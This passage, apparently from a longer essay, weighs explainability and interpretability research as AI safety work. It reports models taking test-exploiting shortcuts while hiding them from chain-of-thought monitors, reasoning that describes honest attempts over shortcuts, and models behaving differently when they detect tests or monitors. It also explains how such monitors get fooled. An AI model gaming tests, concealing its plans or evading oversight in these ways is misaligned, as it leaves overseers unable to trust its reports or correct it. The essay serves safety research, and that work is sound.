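Suppose a coding model earns a reward of 1 whenever its program passes the tests. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, while a shortcut that exploits the tests always passes. The developers read the chain of thought and subtract 0.8 from the reward whenever it mentions a shortcut.

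| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.2 |
| Takes the shortcut and does not mention it | 1 | 1 |

The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than an open shortcut, but the silent shortcut still earns the most reward, no matter how large the penalty is.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes something like this happening in a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning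 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end:

unmentioned: 100 × 0.112 ≈ 11, rising to 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

mentioned: 100 − 11 = 89, falling to 126 − 46 = 80

On this estimate, shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, compared with a 61% fall in vocabulary. The model seems to have discussed many of its shortcuts more briefly or in blander words. Measuring progress by the vocabulary would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

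In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning is why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run. It is not clear that the pressure also caused the extra shortcuts, since models often learn more of them as training goes on.

A penalty can have this effect even when it isn't aimed at shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a common training term, the KL penalty, which keeps a model's outputs close to those it would have produced before training. With this term, models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This is plausibly because the original model would have written honest-sounding reasoning, and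 the term penalized departures from it.

Developers lose a useful way to monitor a model when its chain of thought stops revealing its plans. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that during the training of an advanced reasoning model, an ordinary GPT-4o with a simple prompt was very effective at spotting shortcuts from the chain of thought, which often stated the plan. Developers can act on such a warning without penalising the text. If they correct the tests so that the shortcut no longer passes, they remove the reward for the shortcut itself, and the model gains nothing by leaving the plan out of its chain of thought.

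The hazard is probably greater for models with more control over what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist. Bailey and colleagues' experiment showed that probes are also vulnerable.

### Explainability as a constraint

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a 2020 research agenda by Critch and Krueger, proposes imposing explainability on AI systems as a constraint, which seems to invite this problem. A constraint is stricter than a penalty because it rules out every model that does not meet it, whereas a model can offset a penalty with a larger reward elsewhere. But if the test is whether a reader finds the explanation satisfactory, a model can still pass with an explanation that is plausible and false.

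The proposal could work where the constraint applies to the computation itself. An additive model's curves are its computation, so there is no separate explanation for training to distort. But developers must find a readable model that can do the task, which is realistic for a table of loan data and so far not for a general-purpose language model. Ross and colleagues' penalty is an intermediate case. It trains on an explanation, but a program calculates the gradients from the network itself, so training cannot change them without changing how the network responds to its inputs, at least near the training examples.

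Developers can reward written reasoning for being accurate rather than for looking innocent, as in the experiments in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. In the coding example, suppose a reader guesses from the reasoning whether the model took a shortcut, and the model loses 0.8 if the guess is wrong. Taking the shortcut without mentioning it now earns 0.2, while taking it openly earns 1 and becomes the best choice. This constraint makes the fault visible but does not reduce it. Developers would still have to correct the tests and check the reader's guesses against evidence that the model did not write.

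### Checking that the harm has fallen

A repair can damage abilities that people want to keep. If the probe for Gemini acted alone, it would block about one in 15 harmless cybersecurity questions, some of them from people defending their own systems. But a lower score after a repair does not always mean damage. A model that stops using a hospital's mark will probably do worse on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data. A fair comparison uses images in which the mark is missing or random.

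In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) checked their results more thoroughly. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, while largely preserving general capability. They then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations with an automated auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The faults remained significantly reduced in all three tests.

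None of these repairs started from an explanation of the fault, yet they outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Repairs that do use explanations therefore have a high standard to meet. When a benchmark already measures a fault, developers may get better results by training against the fault directly. Explanations are more useful when nobody has thought of the fault and so no benchmark exists for it.

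For any repair, developers need to measure the harm in a way that does not depend on the explanation they used. Google could see that shortcuts had increased because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. A bank could take pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion and count how often the decisions differ before and after the repair. The pairs should include kinds of applicant that were not used in the repair, in case the model has learned to treat only the familiar kinds fairly. If religion changed 1% of decisions before the repair, the bank would need about 3,000 pairs with no differing decisions to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 0.1%.

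## The argument that explainability research reduces harm

Developers can often repair a known fault without explaining it, so the case for explainability as safety research rests mainly on faults that nobody has found yet. The argument has four premises:

1. Tests of outputs alone will miss some harmful behaviour.
2. Explanations can reveal that behaviour.
3. Someone will notice what the explanations reveal and act on it.
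4. The research does not add more risk than it removes.

Small weaknesses in several premises can together leave little benefit, even if no premise is false. Suppose output tests miss 30% of harmful faults, explanations reveal 40% of the missed ones, and somebody fixes half of those. The research then removes 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6% of the faults, and any risk it adds reduces that benefit.

The best-known statement of the argument is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Amodei and most of the essay's critics write about interpretability, so their arguments apply less to other kinds of explanation, such as counterfactuals.

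### What output tests miss

Amodei distrusts output tests mainly because a model may be deceptive. He compares looking for deception in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. The way they answer may be informative, but it isn't reliable. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that only interpretability could make safeguards highly reliable. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he rejects that view because it holds output tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has equally deep problems. Testers also have cleverer options than asking a model directly. They can question many copies of it, which cannot coordinate, and look for inconsistencies. They can also edit a chain of thought so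 that the model seems to have concluded that nobody is testing it, or set traps that tempt it to reveal its intentions.

A commenter on Nanda's post replied that such tests may look better in research than in practice. The commenter argued that companies put far more effort into making a commercial model seem friendly than researchers put into their experimental models, so a commercial model's outputs may be a worse guide to its aims than its activations are. AuditBench gives this argument little support. When its researchers trained models more thoroughly not to confess, tools that read the models' internals made the investigator slightly less successful.

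Part of this dispute is about what counts as explainability research. Nanda lists reading the chain of thought as an alternative to interpretability, but a chain of thought is also an explanation. If reading it works better than reading activations, that is a reason to prefer one kind of explainability research to another.

When testers miss an ordinary fault, such as an X-ray model's reliance on a hospital's mark on the image, it is usually because they do not know what to try. An explanation can help just by suggesting the test.

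### How much explanations can reveal

Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts. Amodei nevertheless bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei feared that this might be too late, because extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

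In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that "mechanistic" research, which tries to explain a model through its individual neurons and circuits, is probably hopeless. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth as much. If such a short text could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A summary has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

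Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that more than a decade of work has produced almost nothing useful. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, the researchers identified a group of components that seemed to perform one task, but these did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument from size rules out a short description of everything a model does, but a safety check can be narrower. The negative weight on asthma, a single number, was enough to show that a pneumonia model was dangerous. The complaint about results has also become weaker. Since May 2025, Anthropic has used Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to show that a perfect test score was misleading, and Google has put probes into Gemini. However, both companies used patterns spread over many neurons, the approach that Hendrycks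 and Hiscott recommend instead of circuits. Their point about unusual cases also remains reasonable, since sparse autoencoders missed most of the rare features in Korznikov and colleagues' tests.

Nanda is more hopeful about finding evidence of deception than about ruling it out, since nobody knows whether researchers would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to be safe. One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain deception. Another replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model it covered. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

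Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, a statistical study of the field's publications, found that interpretability and explainable AI were contributing more to the field's growth than any other topic. They questioned how useful this work would be in the long run, because no explanation method is guaranteed to work on a system that acts against it. Such a system could give plausible explanations that are wrong in harmful ways. They also expected some future ideas, for instance in science, to be too advanced for any explanation to be both accurate and understandable. They thought it more important to give AI systems the right goals, since a system that shares people's goals has no incentive to harm them.

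An explanation, like a smoke alarm, can reduce harm without guaranteeing safety. Researchers can estimate how many ordinary faults a method misses by planting faults and checking which ones it finds. But that estimate may not apply to a system that has information about the method and acts to defeat it, so Juric and colleagues' objection still stands in that case.

### From a finding to a decision

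Even if people notice a fault, they may be unwilling to act on it. Amodei doubts that AI companies would slow down to deal with a risk, because the technology is worth so much money. Compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, and Amodei thinks interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence, because it could detect deceptive reasoning in a model as it happens.

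Another commenter on Nanda's post doubts that evidence from inside a network would convince other people. A company under commercial pressure could easily dispute what a pattern of activations means. The attack on Hugging Face supports this doubt, since the agents' actions were alarming enough that OpenAI brought in outside investigators even though there was no evidence from inside the network.

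Sceptics can dispute the label that researchers give to a direction in a model's activations. Researchers can get round this problem by using the finding to change the model's behaviour in a way that anyone can recognise. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of being tested, the model misbehaved in some of the scenarios it had previously passed.

Acting on findings can also wear out the method that produced them. Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden test set, which is an independent check only as long as it does not influence training. Developers should therefore avoid training on its results directly, and should not consult it too often while they adjust a model. Suppose a scan misses a certain fault 10% of the time, and after every alarm the developers retrain the model in a way that never removes the fault. If the misses are independent, the chance that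 a faulty version passes within ten attempts is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

The developers may sincerely believe that they have fixed the model, when they have only kept trying until the scan missed the fault.

Amodei proposes legally requiring companies to disclose how they test their models, including how they use interpretability before a release. Outsiders could then see which companies behave more responsibly. He thinks it is too early to make interpretability methods compulsory, because it is not clear what a law should require.

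### When a clean result makes things worse

An explanation method can add risk by giving people false assurance. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 have a dangerous fault. A precaution, such as human approval for every irreversible action, prevents harm from half of the faulty models. A scan finds the fault in 40 of the 100 and raises no false alarms, and the developers withhold those 40.

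| What the developers do | Faulty models that cause harm |
|---|---|
| Use only the precaution | 50 |
| Use only the scan, and drop the precaution for models that pass | 60 |
| Use both, with independent misses | 30 |
| Use both, but the scan finds only faults that the precaution would have handled | 50 |

The scan works, but it increases harm if developers use it instead of the precaution. Of the 960 models that pass, 60 are faulty, so a model that passes still has about a 6% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% before the scan.

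This is a good reason to accept Nanda's more modest case for interpretability as one safeguard among several. Nanda does not expect any current line of research to produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. But a method that often fails can still be valuable if it fails in different cases from the other safeguards. It can also make earlier, less powerful systems safer, and these may be dangerous enough to justify the work.

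False assurance can also spread AI to new uses. Amodei notes that legal requirements for explainable decisions keep opaque models out of areas such as mortgage assessment, and that Anthropic wants to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage in such industries. Faithful explanations may give lenders a useful tool, but explanations that are only plausible remove a legal barrier that was protecting borrowers.

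### Whether understanding speeds up AI

Interpretability research may also do harm by helping developers build more powerful models. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and LawrenceC, 2023) points out that people can more easily improve a system they understand. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain) adds that sufficiently powerful AI would threaten humanity's existence, so research that brings it closer could do more harm than good.

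Their main example is weak because the discovery didn't come from looking inside models. While developing Chinchilla, DeepMind compared the performance of many models and found a better balance between the size of a language model and the computing power used to train it. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* offers a better example, a network design from December 2022 called H3. Interpretability work inspired H3, which can handle longer texts than the transformer, the design behind most language models. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC also report that two papers on improving capabilities cited Anthropic's research on induction heads, parts of a network that continue repeated patterns, as a core motivation.

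Such gains are sometimes intended. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda for the field, lists better training and better use of models among its goals, alongside the detection of unsafe reasoning.

A commenter on Hobbhahn and LawrenceC's post objected that the evidence does not show interpretability to be especially good for capabilities. *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* borrows an idea from biosecurity and argues that interpretability tools, used correctly, help align AI much more than they help make it powerful, although some carry serious risks. Mckernon and Shovelain also consider some projects safer than others. They would prefer researchers to study a model's values rather than its plans, and to make models understandable to people rather than to other AI systems, which might use the knowledge to improve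 themselves. Researchers have largely ignored the second recommendation and now routinely use AI models to label features and carry out audits.

A handful of papers is weak evidence that interpretability has sped up AI much. But Soares warns in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that the risk will grow as the research succeeds, and past results do not refute this. On this view, researchers will find major ways to make models more capable before they understand them well enough to make them safe, so there are reasons to keep even interpretability research private. The worry hardly applies to a counterfactual explanation that tells a loan applicant $10,000 more in savings would have changed the decision, because this information does not help anyone build a more powerful model.

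### Ordinary progress under a safety label

Money meant for safety can also pay for work that would have happened anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use that word for presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. They tested how easily this could happen with popular safety benchmarks:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge.
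2. Find the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differ most, and use it as each model's capabilities score.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

In the table, a higher score always means a safer model. A correlation near 100% means that developers could raise the safety score just by training a more capable model. About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations.

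| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81% |
| Calibration error | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 20% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Ren and colleagues describe three causes of safetywashing. People assume that work by a well-known safety team must be about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. Definitions based on a project's purpose offer limited protection against this.

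The study left out transparency because the area had no well-established benchmarks, so it does not show how common the problem is in explainability research. The problem could easily arise there, since a score for how clear and complete a chain of thought is might rise just because newer models write better. Researchers could check this by running the same correlation on any new measure of explainability. Monitorability fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that this measure, at least, does not improve automatically with each new model.

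### What 53 experts would fund

Whether the research is worth paying for also depends on how fast it can progress. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Each rated only the areas they knew, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for two statements:

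- Importance: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
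| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Mechanistic understanding of how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (finding out what a model knows but does not reveal) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Explainability (why a model gives a specific output) | 4.00 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

O'Brien and colleagues class mechanistic understanding of reasoning and eliciting latent knowledge as important but not tractable with $10 million, and think both probably need larger programmes over more years. However, on a scale where 3 is neutral, the experts on average leaned slightly towards expecting progress even on that budget.

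O'Brien and colleagues ranked research areas by importance multiplied by tractability, and validating and applying interpretability methods came 13th. The experts agreed closely about this area, but they disagreed more about feature and circuit analysis than about almost any other. Small differences between scores mean little because so few people rated each area and some may have favoured their own field.

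The importance ratings also support the argument less than they seem to. Respondents must imagine that researchers have solved the problems and that people have applied the solutions, so the ratings presuppose that explanations will reveal faults and that someone will act on them. The statement does not cover added risk, and its threshold for severe harm excludes most faults in a single bank's or hospital's model.

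### Ordinary faults and deceptive systems

The argument requires much weaker assumptions for an X-ray model that relies on a hospital's mark in the image than for an advanced system that deliberately deceives its developers.

| Premise | Ordinary fault | Deceptive system |
|---|---|---|
| Output tests miss it | Testers are unlikely to try the right inputs | Even clever tests fail, because the system recognises them or hides its aims |
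| Explanations reveal it | The method finds faults that equally cheap tests would miss | The method works even when the system tries to mislead it |
| Someone acts | A developer will repair or withdraw one model | A company or government accepts the evidence despite an enormous cost |
| The research adds little risk | A clean result does not displace better precautions | The same, and the research does not bring dangerous systems closer faster than it makes them safer |

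Only the argument for using explainability on deceptive systems needs explanations that withstand deliberate obstruction, or depends much on whether interpretability speeds up AI. Juric and colleagues' doubt about guarantees and Soares's warning could both be right without weakening the case for auditing an X-ray model. A method that reveals such a model's reliance on hospital marks may still be useless against a system that hides its aims.

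Some current models fall between the two. GPT-6 Astra shortened its reasoning in one evaluation after learning that a monitor was present, although nobody has shown that it meant to hide anything. To find faults in such a model, an explanation method has to work even when the model behaves differently under observation, whether or not the model intends to deceive.
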